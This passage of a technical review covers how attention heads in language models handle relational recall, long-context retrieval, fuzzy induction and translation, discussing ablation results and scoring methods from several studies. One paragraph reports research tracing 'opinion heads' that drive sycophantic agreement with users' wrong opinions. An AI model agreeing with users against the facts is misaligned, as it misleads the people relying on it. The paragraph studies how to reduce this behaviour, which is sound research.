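The ablations used 13 relations and a prompt for each, such as "The capital of France is". For each relation, Elhelo and Geva ranked the heads by their score on it and zeroed the outputs of the highest-ranked ones at the last position of the prompt, adding heads until they reached a limit or accuracy fell to zero. They repeated this with an equal number of random heads and averaged the results over five draws. These are the results for country to capital.

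| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing relation heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The most striking of these drops, from 0.97 to 0.00, occurred in both Pythia models. In the 12B model, accuracy on tasks for other relations barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.90, so removing the 75 heads didn't break the model in general.

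Those 75 heads are more than twice the 31 that passed the 15% threshold, because the ablations continued down the ranking to include heads with any score above zero. The collapse in Pythia 12B therefore can't be attributed to the 31 heads alone. The result is cleaner in GPT-2 xl, where 60 heads passed the threshold and accuracy reached zero after the top 38 were ablated.

The ablation experiment leaves some doubt about where the model stores the fact. By the time a middle-layer head attends to "France", earlier MLPs may already have added information about Paris to the vector there. Ablation would then show only that the head carries the capital to the end of the prompt. The score computed from the weights reduces this doubt because it leaves out every MLP except the first. A head with a high score can map "France" to "Paris" with very little help from the layers in between, and the ablation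 shows that the model needs such heads to answer.

Other relations gave more mixed results. In Pythia 12B, removing the relation heads cut accuracy by at least 32% for all ten relations that the model could already handle, while removing random heads never cut it by more than 13%. But removing the heads for comparatives (big to bigger) also lowered accuracy on other tasks from 0.92 to 0.63.

The ablations don't show that the models depend on these heads for translation. The prompt gave three examples of English words with their Spanish equivalents and then a new word. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing 54 heads moved accuracy from 0.94 to 0.97. In the 70B model, removing 175 heads lowered it from 0.91 to 0.85. These models must have other ways to produce the Spanish word. One reason might be that an OV circuit writes the same thing whatever the current token is. A head that turns "cat" into "gato"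 would do so in an English sentence too, unless its attention pattern prevented it, so it is poorly suited to translation. Heads that are specific to translation instead follow the source sentence. Elhelo and Geva ran no ablations for French or for synonyms, so for those relations there is evidence that the heads can produce the related word, but not that the model uses them to do so.

### Retrieval when no words match

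Work on retrieval grew out of the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and then asks about it. Wu and colleagues used this test to find heads they named retrieval heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes their method as giving a head credit for an answer token if the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the hidden sentence when the model produces that token. A head's score is the fraction of answer tokens for which it gets credit. This measures literal copying, so it may miss heads that find the right passage by its meaning.

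*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by having the question and the needle share as few words as possible. An example in The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts* hides the sentence "Yuki actually lives next to the Semperoper" and asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the Semperoper is an opera house in Dresden.

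The name "Yuki" does appear in the needle, though. The hard part is linking the question to the right sentence, which requires recalling knowledge from the weights. The model then has to retrieve the name from the text. A researcher who wants to study retrieval therefore has to look at what heads write once they've found the passage.

Gema and colleagues did this with a method they call LOCOS. When the model is about to produce the correct answer token $y$, they calculate how much each head adds to that token's logit from each position $j$ in the text:

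$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^{\top}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $u_y$ is the unembedding row for the answer token. The formula multiplies the head's attention to position $j$ by the amount its OV circuit would add to the answer's logit if the head attended only to that position.

The LOCOS paper's illustration has two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention, but its output is unrelated to "Yuki", so it contributes about zero to the answer's logit. Head B gives it only 8% but adds 1.3 to that logit. A method based only on attention would pick head A, while LOCOS picks head B.

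A head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki" because it reads the running vector $x_j$ at that position, which includes whatever earlier heads have written there. If "Yuki" came earlier in the sentence, an earlier head may have recorded the name at "Tower", much as a previous-token head records "Mr" at "Dursley". Head B may then be copying that record, even though the token it attends to differs from the one it writes. MAPS would not detect this link, since the embedding of "Tower" contains no information about Yuki.

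A head that recalls facts stored in the model could also score well on $\phi_j$. Gema and colleagues give the example of a transforming head that attends to "Paris" and produces "France", which requires no other information from the text. The high-scoring heads count as retrieving heads because the answers in the benchmark, NOLIMA, are characters whose whereabouts are stated only in the needle.

Heads also raise some tokens regardless of what they attend to, for instance because the tokens are common. To cancel this, Gema and colleagues compare the needle with everything else. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the text up to that point has $N$, the score is

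$$S = \Phi^{+} - \Phi^{-}, \qquad \Phi^{+} = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j, \qquad \Phi^{-} = \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

averaged over all the answer tokens in trials that the model got right. The fraction in front of the second sum scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. In a made-up example, a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens adds 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, which comes to only 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the score is about 4.5.

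### Removing the heads that retrieve

Gema and colleagues scored the heads of six models from three families (Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo-3.1) on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They then tested the top heads on 800 other NOLIMA questions. To disable a head, they replaced its query with its average query, so its attention no longer depended on the content of the current token, and left its OV circuit unchanged. They measured the effect with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how much of the expected answer appears, in order, in the model's output. Qwen3-8B scores 0.401 with all its heads working. These are its scores with the top 5 and top 50 heads disabled, by ranking method.

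| How the heads were ranked | Top 5 disabled | Top 50 disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention only, with the same needle contrast | – | 0.148 |
| Wu and colleagues' score on the literal test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score on NOLIMA | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the heads chosen by the best token-matching baseline brought it to 0.292, and choosing heads by $\phi_j$ with the needle contrast brought it to 0.000. Roughly half of the improvement from 0.292 to 0.000 comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, and the other half from looking at the OV circuit. When Gema and colleagues kept the needle contrast but replaced $\phi_j$ with the attention weight alone, disabling 50 heads brought the score down to 0.148.

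Wu and colleagues' score fails on NOLIMA, where the best head gets 0.03, compared with 0.97 on the literal test. A head could in principle score on NOLIMA by attending mostly to the answer's name and copying it, since the name is usually in the needle. Almost none do so consistently, which fits the idea that the useful heads read the name from other positions.

Results in the other models are mostly similar. Disabling the top 50 heads in the LOCOS ranking lowers the model's score to nearly zero in five of the six models, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. But including the OV part of the LOCOS score makes little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and it makes the ranking worse in Gemma-3-27B. Disabling 20 heads there lowers the model's score to 0.118 with the attention-only ranking, but only to 0.369 with LOCOS.

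Gema and colleagues suspected that LOCOS was missing indirect effects in Gemma-3-27B, because it counts only what a head adds directly to the final logits. They tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, which learns a linear map from each layer's vectors to the model's final prediction. This closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but it picked worse heads at the top of the ranking. They conclude that in this model, where heads attend is a better guide to their importance than any linear measure of what they write. Nobody has explained this exception, which limits the method.

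LOCOS selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so removing them should hurt the correct answer even if they retrieved nothing. Gema and colleagues tested this objection by disabling the heads with the most negative scores. By their account, these heads also contribute a lot to the answer's logit, but from outside the needle. Disabling 50 of them did no more damage than disabling random heads.

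On a strict reading of the control, I would expect that from some of these heads for a different reason. A head that reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score, as Gema and colleagues' derivation shows, and removing it should make the answer more likely. The bottom 50 may include both kinds of head, which would make the control weaker than it looks.

The stronger evidence against the objection is that the top heads matter for only some answers. With those heads disabled, the models still answered questions such as "Which country does Paris belong to?", popular trivia questions and two-number sums about as well as before. Those answers also need a boost to their logits, which evidently comes from elsewhere in the model.

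This also separates retrieval from recall, since models can still name the country that Paris belongs to, the kind of task MAPS covers, without the heads that retrieve. The opposite experiment would disable the country-to-capital heads and then test retrieval from a long text. Elhelo and Geva's control tasks don't test this because they were other relations between pairs of words. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* also distinguishes heads that retrieve information from the prompt from heads that store the model's knowledge about entities. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared few-shot tasks that draw on stored knowledge with tasks that depend on the context, and found that every model except Mamba-1.4B relied on different heads for the two.

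The heads that LOCOS finds don't work by meaning alone, since disabling them also lowered scores on the literal test in five of the six models, although scores on NOLIMA always fell more. The ranking is more reliable for a group of heads than for any single head. When Gema and colleagues used activation patching to rank heads one at a time, only 2 of the top 10 in Qwen3-8B and 3 of the top 10 in Gemma-3-12B matched the LOCOS top 10. Disabling the LOCOS heads also lowered accuracy on other long-context tasks. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where a question draws on several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects that characters move. In 6 of the 12 combinations of these two tasks and six models, disabling the heads chosen by LOCOS lowered accuracy more than disabling those chosen by any other ranking.

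In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) identified related "opinion heads", which carry a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt, even when the user only describes the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without naming it. These heads have low prefix-matching and copying scores. Ablating them makes models agree much less often with wrong opinions but hardly affects the models' factual accuracy.

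### A causal test for semantic induction heads

In Ren and colleagues' letter experiments, letters stand in for entities, so the model has nothing to recall about them and the task is closer to retrieval. The researchers likewise describe relations as dependent on the input, whereas copying works the same way in every context.

The grammar experiments are harder to classify because they keep the original words. A head that recalls "Paris" from "France" will score well on the index in any text that contains both, so requiring the related token to be in the text already doesn't rule out recall. If Ren and colleagues applied their formula to bare embeddings, as their definition of $x$ implies, they were in effect reading one row of $M$ and keeping only the columns for words in the context, which measures recall.

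A causal test would need prompts whose answer depends only on the relation. Pairs of short texts with the same letters but opposite relations would work, with each text followed by "The purpose of B is".

| Text | Correct next token |
|---|---|
| We use B for C and D for F. | C |
| We use B for F and D for C. | F |
| For C we use B, and for F we use D. | C |
| For F we use B, and for C we use D. | F |

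The model first has to complete these texts correctly, which a model of 1.8 billion parameters may not do. If it does, a researcher can run it on the first text, save one head's output at the last position and insert it into a run on the second. A head that carries the relation should move the prediction from F towards C. A head that promotes capital letters in general writes much the same thing in both runs, so swapping its output changes little. Swapping the output of a successor head that promotes C whenever it attends to B also changes little.

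Word order distinguishes a semantic induction head from one that copies. In "We use B for C", the vector at B can't contain anything about C, because C comes later. A head that gives the right answer there is probably attending to C and copying it. In "For C we use B", the vector at B can include a record of C, so a head could attend to B and write C, as the definition requires. A researcher can confirm that the head reads from B by patching only the information it takes from that position.

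Patching one head at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other, so the test also needs a group ablation that disables the 5 to 15 heads with the highest index for a relation. The damage should be compared with the effect of disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers. Questions about capitals and a simple copying task would show whether the damage is specific to relations in the text. The grammar relations need their own prompt pairs, such as "a nice pen and a red cup" and "a red pen and a nice cup", each followed by "The pen is". If heads with a high relation index change these answers no more than low-scoring heads in the same layers, the index isn't finding the heads the model uses to relate one word to another.

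## Matching similar tokens instead of identical ones

Semantic induction heads depart from ordinary induction in what they write. A head can also depart from it in what it matches, so that a sentence about a doctor helps the model predict a later sentence about a physician. Olsson and colleagues describe this as a fuzzy or nearest-neighbour version of induction and write it as

$$[A^*][B^*] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B], \qquad A^* \approx A, \quad B^* \approx B$$

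At token $A$, the head attends to $B^*$, which followed an earlier token $A^*$ that resembles $A$. It then raises the logit of $B$, which resembles $B^*$. The QK circuit matches $A$ with $A^*$, and the OV circuit maps $B^*$ to $B$. In literal induction, $A^*$ is identical to $A$ and $B^*$ is identical to $B$.

A nearest-neighbour method predicts the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of similar past cases. For a head that works this way, the past cases are the earlier tokens in the text, and the outcome of each is the token that followed it. The number of past cases grows as the text goes on, so the head should help more with later tokens. The token-loss difference measures this increase.

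The definition requires only that the tokens be similar in some embedding space. Almost any two tokens are close together in some space, so the definition can fit almost any attention pattern after the fact. A convincing claim of fuzzy matching needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on where the head attends.

### One rule for literal and fuzzy copying

Suppose a head is at the word "doctor" and scores each earlier token by how well the word before it matches. The score is 6 for an identical word, 3 for a near-synonym and 0 for an unrelated word. The softmax gives each token a weight proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is its score, so the weights are in the ratio 403 to 20 to 1. These are the head's attention weights in two made-up texts, one with an earlier "doctor" and one without.

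| Earlier words | Score | Attention if "doctor" occurred before | Attention if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor laughed | 6 | 95% | – |
| physician nodded | 3 | 5% | 91% |
| table wobbled | 0 | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| river froze | 0 | – | 4.5% |

The head applies the same rule in both texts, promoting "laughed" in the first and "nodded" in the second. It seems to copy literally whenever the text contains an identical match, because a score gap of 3 makes the weight on that match 20 times larger.

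The percentages depend on how much other text there is. With 200 unrelated tokens, the identical match gets 65% of the attention, while the near-synonym gets only 9% when there is no identical match. A match needs a score of about 5.3, the natural logarithm of 200, to get half of the attention when the 200 other tokens score 0. A head with these scores would therefore match synonyms in a short text but almost only identical words in a long one.

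Heads can also attend to a token that contributes almost nothing, such as the marker at the start of the text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that about 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, goes to these "sink" tokens. With a sink scoring 4 added to the example, the identical match still gets 84% of the attention, but the near-synonym gets 26% and most of the rest goes to the sink. How strictly a head matches can therefore depend on the sink's score, which is unrelated to the words being compared.

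### Longer matches count for more

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that small models learn to adjust this strictness to their data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the two before it. Heads in the first layer copy the preceding tokens into each position. A head in the second layer then compares the latest two tokens with the two that came before each earlier position $j$, and attends to $j$ in proportion to

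$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M_j} \beta_r\Big)$$

where $M_j$ is the set of places at which the two contexts agree and $\beta_r$ is how much agreement at place $r$ counts. If each $\beta$ is 2, a half match has a weight of 7.4 and a full match 54.6, so eight half matches outvote one full match. If each $\beta$ is very large, only full matches count and the head simply tallies what followed them.

The models learned to match contexts differently depending on the data. In one task, each two-token context had its own unrelated distribution of next tokens, so matching only one of the two tokens did not help predict the next token. Models with a start-of-text token attended to full matches and to that token. In another task, contexts that shared their most recent token had similar distributions, and the models also attended to half matches, giving more weight to agreement on the most recent token than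 on the older one.

In these experiments, a partial match means that fewer tokens are identical, not that tokens have similar meanings. The vocabulary was five arbitrary symbols, all equally different from one another. The formula would work just as well with a graded score for similar tokens, but learning one would not have helped these models.

Oskin found the same preference for longer matches in Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Averaged over all heads, a token that follows a one-token match gets 1.71 times as much attention as other tokens at the same distance. This ratio rises to 3.80 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens. Of the 107 heads that respond most strongly to one-token matches, 101 respond at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones. For one head in layer 18, the ratio rises from 20.7 to 176.3.

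Counting shared tokens doesn't explain everything these heads do. Oskin selected 16 heads that are good at predicting the next word from an earlier occurrence of the current one, and compared their choices with a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest matching run of words. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads made a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong. In about four-fifths of those, the occurrence they chose shared no preceding token with the current passage. For example, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach" based on "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene. They seem to pick an occurrence by its subject matter, although Oskin did not measure how often such occurrences would turn up by chance and ablated no heads. The comparison also required the current word to be identical, so only the surrounding context could match loosely.

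### Does loose matching improve predictions?

Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models*, built an induction head by hand and compared a strict version with a fuzzy one. The strict version finds the longest earlier passage that exactly matches the end of the text and predicts whatever followed it. The fuzzy version compares the end of the text with every earlier passage of the same length, and adds a fraction of a count for the token that followed each one. The fraction is

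$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)}{0.1}\right)$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are vectors for the two passages. An identical passage counts as 1, a passage with a cosine similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 counts as 0.05.

Kim and colleagues also provide an independent measure of similarity, which the definition of fuzzy induction lacks. They count two passages as similar if a language model predicts similar next tokens after them, and they train a small network of three or four layers to produce vectors that reflect this. On this measure, "doctor" and "physician" are similar, but so are many pairs with different or opposite meanings, such as "Monday" and "Friday" or "hot" and "cold".

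These are the shares of next tokens that each version predicted correctly from a context of 1,024 tokens, with text split by GPT-2's tokenizer.

| Test text | Strict matching | Fuzzy matching | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | 36.7% | 41.1% | 46.9% |
| FineWeb | 17.2% | 25.2% | 39.0% |
| The Pile | 37.0% | 38.7% | 52.3% |

Fuzzy matching also beat strict matching on all three texts with Llama 2's tokenizer, by 5.7 to 8.7 percentage points. Its advantage comes from the majority of cases, where the longest exact match is shorter than three tokens. Strict matching is at least as reliable when the match is long, and the full system uses it for matches longer than eight or nine tokens. Because fuzzy matching improves prediction so much, training should push transformers towards it, but this result doesn't show that transformers contain heads that do it. The hand-built version is also only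 half of fuzzy induction, because it always copies the exact token that followed the match.

Similar meaning doesn't help when it fails to predict what comes next. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026, *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*) gave a model one written sentence with its spoken version, then asked it to speak another sentence. The example improved the result when it shared words with the new sentence, but not when its words were only similar in meaning. Kim and colleagues' measure would predict this, since in this task the word "uncle" leads to the sound of "uncle", which doesn't help the model pronounce "cousin".

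### The pattern-matching head

Olsson and colleagues report a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that finds the right match even when shared words point to the wrong one. They generated lines of two words, a colon and a number, in which the number depends on the kinds of words:

| First word | Second word | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | animal | 0 | April fish |
| month | fruit | 1 | June grape |
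| colour | animal | 2 | purple frog |
| colour | fruit | 3 | blue pear |

The numbers are arbitrary, so a model can only learn them from earlier lines. At the colon after "January bird", the head attends mainly to the line "April fish" and largely skips "grey bird". A head that counted shared tokens would do the opposite, because "grey bird:" shares its last two tokens with "January bird:", while "April fish:" shares only the colon.

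On a range of similar problems, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Olsson and colleagues give no baseline, but if the four kinds of line are equally common, a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels would put 25% on correct ones. A head that distinguished months from colours but ignored the second word would put 50% there. The real head therefore seems to use both words, though imperfectly.

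The head also passes the standard test on repeated random tokens. Its prefix-matching score is 0.94, compared with 0.75 for a head that Olsson and colleagues chose as their example of literal copying. Its copying score is 0.69, compared with 0.89 for the literal-copying head. By their definition, it is an ordinary induction head that also matches by category.

In both the web version and the PDF, the paper's text puts the head in layer 26 of 40, but the table of scores puts it in layer 8. The difference matters because a head in layer 26 can use three times as many earlier layers to recognise "January" as a month.

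The evidence comes from one head on one family of artificial texts. Olsson and colleagues call their examples anecdotal, and they did no ablations on their full-scale models, so the head's contribution to the model's answers is unknown. The task also tests only loose matching and not loose copying, since the head has to copy the label exactly.

### Loose heads or abstract inputs

Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations for why one head would both copy random tokens and match by category. The head may have learned a general rule for completing patterns, which produces literal copying when a text repeats itself exactly. They compare this to translation, where translating English into English is the same as copying it. Alternatively, the head may only match tokens with similar vectors, while earlier layers give different words similar vectors. If those layers give "doctor" and "physician"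 nearly the same vector, the head will match the two words.

The explanations are compatible. Heads should match somewhat loosely even without special learning, because similar keys get similar scores unless the head greatly magnifies the direction in which they differ. A head therefore has to learn to distinguish near-synonyms.

Path patching could show how much each explanation contributes. Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for every later part of the model, while path patching changes it along only one connection. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) applies the method to induction and measures how much of the behaviour comes from the minimal circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head. A researcher could use it to give an induction head only the raw token embeddings and the previous-token head's copy of them, and test it on identical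 words and on synonyms. If the head still matched identical words but no longer matched synonyms, earlier layers must have been making the synonyms alike. If it still matched both, the loose matching would come from the head or from the embeddings themselves.

Using words that span several tokens would make this test sharper. Oskin compared the embeddings in Mistral-7B with human ratings of how closely 6,607 pairs of words are related. The correlation was 0.63 for single-token words and 0.15 for multi-token words. After about five layers, the vector at the last token of a multi-token word gave a correlation of 0.59. A head could therefore find synonyms of single-token words in the raw embeddings, but for multi-token words it depends on earlier layers.

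The pattern-matching head must also depend to some degree on earlier layers. Every label follows a colon, so a head with access only to the current token and the one before each label could not tell the lines apart. Earlier layers have to move information about "January" and "bird" to the colon. That information could be the words themselves, in which case the head would have to group January with April, or it could be the categories "month" and "animal". Patching the output of the earlier MLPs at those two words would help distinguish these possibilities. If the head really is in layer 8, fewer earlier components could be responsible.

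### Heads that match speech with text

Speech recognition is a cleaner case because researchers can change the inputs without changing the heads. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, studied systems that join a speech encoder to a language model without retraining either. The only trained part is a small network that turns the encoder's output into vectors in the language model's embedding space, one for every 100 milliseconds of audio. The language model processes these vectors as if they were text and generates a transcript.

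A transcript repeats the speech in another form, so induction could produce it. After the model writes a word, an induction head would match it with the stretch of speech in which the speaker said it, attend to the next stretch, and promote the next word. To test this, Fedorchenko and Alumäe picked the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on random text tokens and prevented them from attending to the speech. They did the same to random sets of ten heads from the same layers. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The ranges cover three training runs.

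| Language model | All heads working | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

The effect is large in Gemma, where ten heads are about 5% of the total, and small in Ministral, which still transcribes well without them. Within the speech, the heads' attention peaks on the word the model is about to write for 64–76% of tokens, compared with 45–56% for an equal number of heads that attend most to the speech overall.

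These heads learned to match text with text, and they stayed fixed while only the network that prepares their inputs was trained. A head can therefore match two very different kinds of signal if something else converts them into a form it can compare. This shows that the account based on earlier layers is workable, though the mapping network here was trained on transcribed speech, and a language model has to learn its own abstractions from predicting text. The match may also be less fuzzy than it seems, because if the network maps each stretch of speech almost exactly to the embedding of the spoken word, the heads are doing nearly literal induction on a noisy copy of the transcript.

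### Matching through a relation

Some useful matches link words that can't replace each other. In "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. The girl has a", the next word should be "dog", but the model has to know that Mary is a girl to find it. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "induction head" for heads that could make this connection. It defines an induction head as one that finds an earlier token with some semantic relation to the current one, then attends to a token grammatically linked to that earlier token. Here the head would go from "girl" to "Mary" and then to "dog", which is the object of the verb rather than the word right after "Mary". Literal induction is the special case in which the relation is "same" and the linked token comes next.

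Ni and colleagues traced which heads matter in Vicuna-33B, a chat model with 60 layers of 52 heads, and listed several that fit this description, such as head 8 in layer 12 and head 47 in layer 15. But in all eight tasks they traced, the question repeats a person's name from an earlier sentence, so the lookup step uses the relation "same". The traced circuits show heads that skip over "has" to reach the object, but not heads that get from "girl" to "Mary".

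The benchmark includes tasks where the lookup depends on a relation such as "is a", and accuracy fell as Ni and colleagues replaced more of the "same" relations with others. When they did this for both the lookup and the answer and added a negation, even GPT-4 (the April 2024 version) scored below 40%. They also classified 100 wrong answers each from GPT-4 and Vicuna. In 79 of GPT-4's errors and 88 of Vicuna's, the model gave a property of the wrong item in the text, for instance "fruit" instead of "animal". This suggests that the models could usually classify the items but failed to find the right one. Forcing the relevant heads to attend to the correct tokens raised Vicuna's accuracy substantially, so the attention pattern was at least part of the problem.

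Matching related words becomes less reliable as the distance between them grows. Oskin hid a code next to a distinctive word in a long document, then asked for the code once by using that word and once by describing it, as "the pet" describes a cat. When the code was 1,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B answered 95% of the questions that used a description. At 5,000 tokens it answered 63%. At 32,000 tokens it answered 6 of 81, though it still answered 72 of 81 questions that used the word itself. Llama-3.1-70B did better at short range, but at 128,000 tokens it answered none of the 82 questions that used a description.

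Oskin's results suggest that this is not due only to dilution, the effect in the earlier softmax example where a middling score loses out as the number of competing tokens grows. In another test, Mistral could read the hidden passage from just beyond its most recent 8,000 tokens, with less text competing for attention. It answered 24 of 25 questions that used the word and 1 of 25 that used the description. Asking the model to name the described thing first helped much more, raising its score from 9 to 56 out of 81. Once the model had written the word, it could look for an exact match. These tests measure the whole model and not individual heads, but they show that a model can succeed at fuzzy matching in short prompts and fail at it in long ones.

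### Is a head that matches only by meaning an induction head?

The pattern-matching head is easy to classify because it passes the random-token test. A head that matches by meaning but fails the test is harder to classify. Under Olsson and colleagues' definition, it isn't an induction head, even if it completes patterns well in ordinary text. Other descriptions are broader. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an induction head as one that looks for a sufficiently similar earlier token. For example, if a text contains "The cat sat" and later "The dog", the head promotes "sat".

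A head that matches by meaning should also match a word with itself, yet it fails the test on random tokens. One possible reason is that many tokens are word fragments with no meaning alone, and earlier layers may produce nothing useful from a string of them. If so, the head would pass on randomly ordered whole words. Alternatively, the head may attend correctly but fail the copying half of the test because later layers have to process its output before it affects the prediction. Olsson and colleagues suspect this is why a translation head has a copying score of only 0.20.

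A test that accepts similar tokens would still have to stop learned word associations from passing as matches, as the random order does in the original test. It would also have to measure attention, because copying scores alone aren't enough. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name, found that most of the heads that copy or suppress names also affect the prediction of the correct next token on repeated random text. It identified only two induction heads among the 20 heads that contribute most to that prediction.

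A test for fuzzy induction could list 50 unrelated words in random order, followed by a near-synonym of each in the same order, and measure how much each synonym attends to the word after its partner in the first list. Suppose "lantern" comes after "doctor" in that list. Nothing learned in training predicts this order, so a head that attends from "physician" to "lantern" suggests that it matched "physician" with "doctor". Replacing the synonyms with unrelated words would show how much attention goes there anyway, for example because the head simply attends a fixed distance back.

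A head that passes this version but fails the original uses the text to predict that what followed one word will follow a similar one. That is still induction in the sense that gave the heads their name, so "fuzzy induction head" would be a reasonable label. Reserving "induction head" for heads that pass the literal test would avoid some of the confusion in the literature, where similar terms already refer to different things. Ni and colleagues' generalised heads are attention heads in a trained model, whereas Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) use "generalized induction head" for a hand-built search procedure in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, the later version of their work.

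## Heads that follow a sentence in another language

Translation needs both loose matching and loose writing. Olsson and colleagues found many induction heads that can translate and closely studied one, in layer 7 of their 40-layer model.

### The temple sentence

Their example is one sentence in English, French and German, on consecutive lines: "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen", "C'est le plus grand temple que j'ai jamais vu", and "Das ist der größte Tempel, den ich je gesehen habe". As the model processes the French and German lines, the head attends to the earlier words that correspond to whatever comes next. Literal induction would help little, since "temple" is the only word that any two of the lines share.

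If the lines of text were identical, the head's attention would move forward one token at a time, making a straight diagonal on a plot of current against attended positions. Here the diagonal wanders, which Olsson and colleagues attribute to differences in word order and in the number of tokens per word. French uses two words, "plus grand", for "largest", so the head should stay on "largest" for two steps. German puts the verb at the end, so the head should jump.

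The table applies two possible rules to the German line. Under the fuzzy induction rule, the head matches the current German word with its English equivalent and attends to the English word that follows. Under the next-in-meaning rule, which matches Olsson and colleagues' description of the head, it attends to the English equivalent of the next German word.

| Current German word | Next German word | Target under fuzzy induction | Target under next-in-meaning |
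|---|---|---|---|
| Das | ist | is | is |
| ist | der | the | the |
| der | größte | largest | largest |
| größte | Tempel | temple | temple |
| Tempel | (comma) | that | no equivalent |
| (comma) | den | no match | that |
| den | ich | I | I |
| ich | je | 've | ever |
| je | gesehen | seen | seen |
| gesehen | habe | (full stop) | 've |
| habe | (full stop) | ever | (full stop) |

The two rules mostly predict the same attention until "ich". In English, "'ve" follows "I", but German puts its equivalent, "habe", at the end and continues with "je" ("ever"). Under the next-in-meaning rule, the head skips "'ve" at "ich", attends to it at "gesehen" and attends to the full stop at "habe". The head forms its query from the vector at the current word, so the few layers below would already have to have added information about German word order to that vector. The attention at "ich", "gesehen" and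 "habe" can distinguish the two rules, but the general shape of the line can't, because fuzzy induction would also produce a wandering line.

### Why other components have to finish the job

The head has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on repeated random tokens, higher than that of Olsson and colleagues' literal-copying head, but its copying score is only 0.20, far below the literal head's. On the temple lines too, even where the head attends to the right word, it doesn't always raise the logit of the translation directly, but its direct effect on the correct words is positive overall. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further.

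The OV circuit is another reason to expect this, because its output for a given attended word doesn't depend on the current token. The English line comes first, so the vector at "largest" is the same whether the model is about to write "plus" or "größte". The head could raise the logits of the French and German words together, but it can't favour the German word only in the German line.

Another part of the model has to determine the language. Some component could make German tokens more likely in general, or later layers could turn the head's output into a German word. The limit is weaker if a prompt names the target language before the source sentence, because the vectors at the source words can then include that information.

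Whether the translation head counts as an induction head depends on how much copying the definition requires. Olsson and colleagues require copying but set no minimum, so this head's score of 0.20 is enough. They also describe all their example heads as scoring highly on both tests, which overstates this head's copying score. A copying threshold of 0.5 would exclude it but keep their pattern-matching head, which scores 0.69. The translation head matches like an ordinary induction head, but its low copying score is consistent with it writing something closer to a word's meaning than to the word itself.

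### Token alignment heads

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) searched many models for "token alignment heads", their name for heads that attend to the source word matching the one the model is about to produce. The figures for their work come from a summary of *Token Alignment Heads* on the Paper Notes website.

They started from FLORES-101, a collection of sentences with translations into 101 languages, and used GPT-4o to mark which source token each token of a translation corresponds to. They kept only the pairs that GPT-4o marked with a confidence above 0.9. Then they had a model translate and checked, for each new token with a known source token, whether a head's largest attention weight fell on that source token. A head's Translation Score is

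$$\mathrm{TS}_h = \frac{g_h}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of new tokens that have a known source token and $g_h$ is the number for which head $h$ attended most to the right one. A head whose average score for a language pair is above 0.1 counts as a token alignment head.

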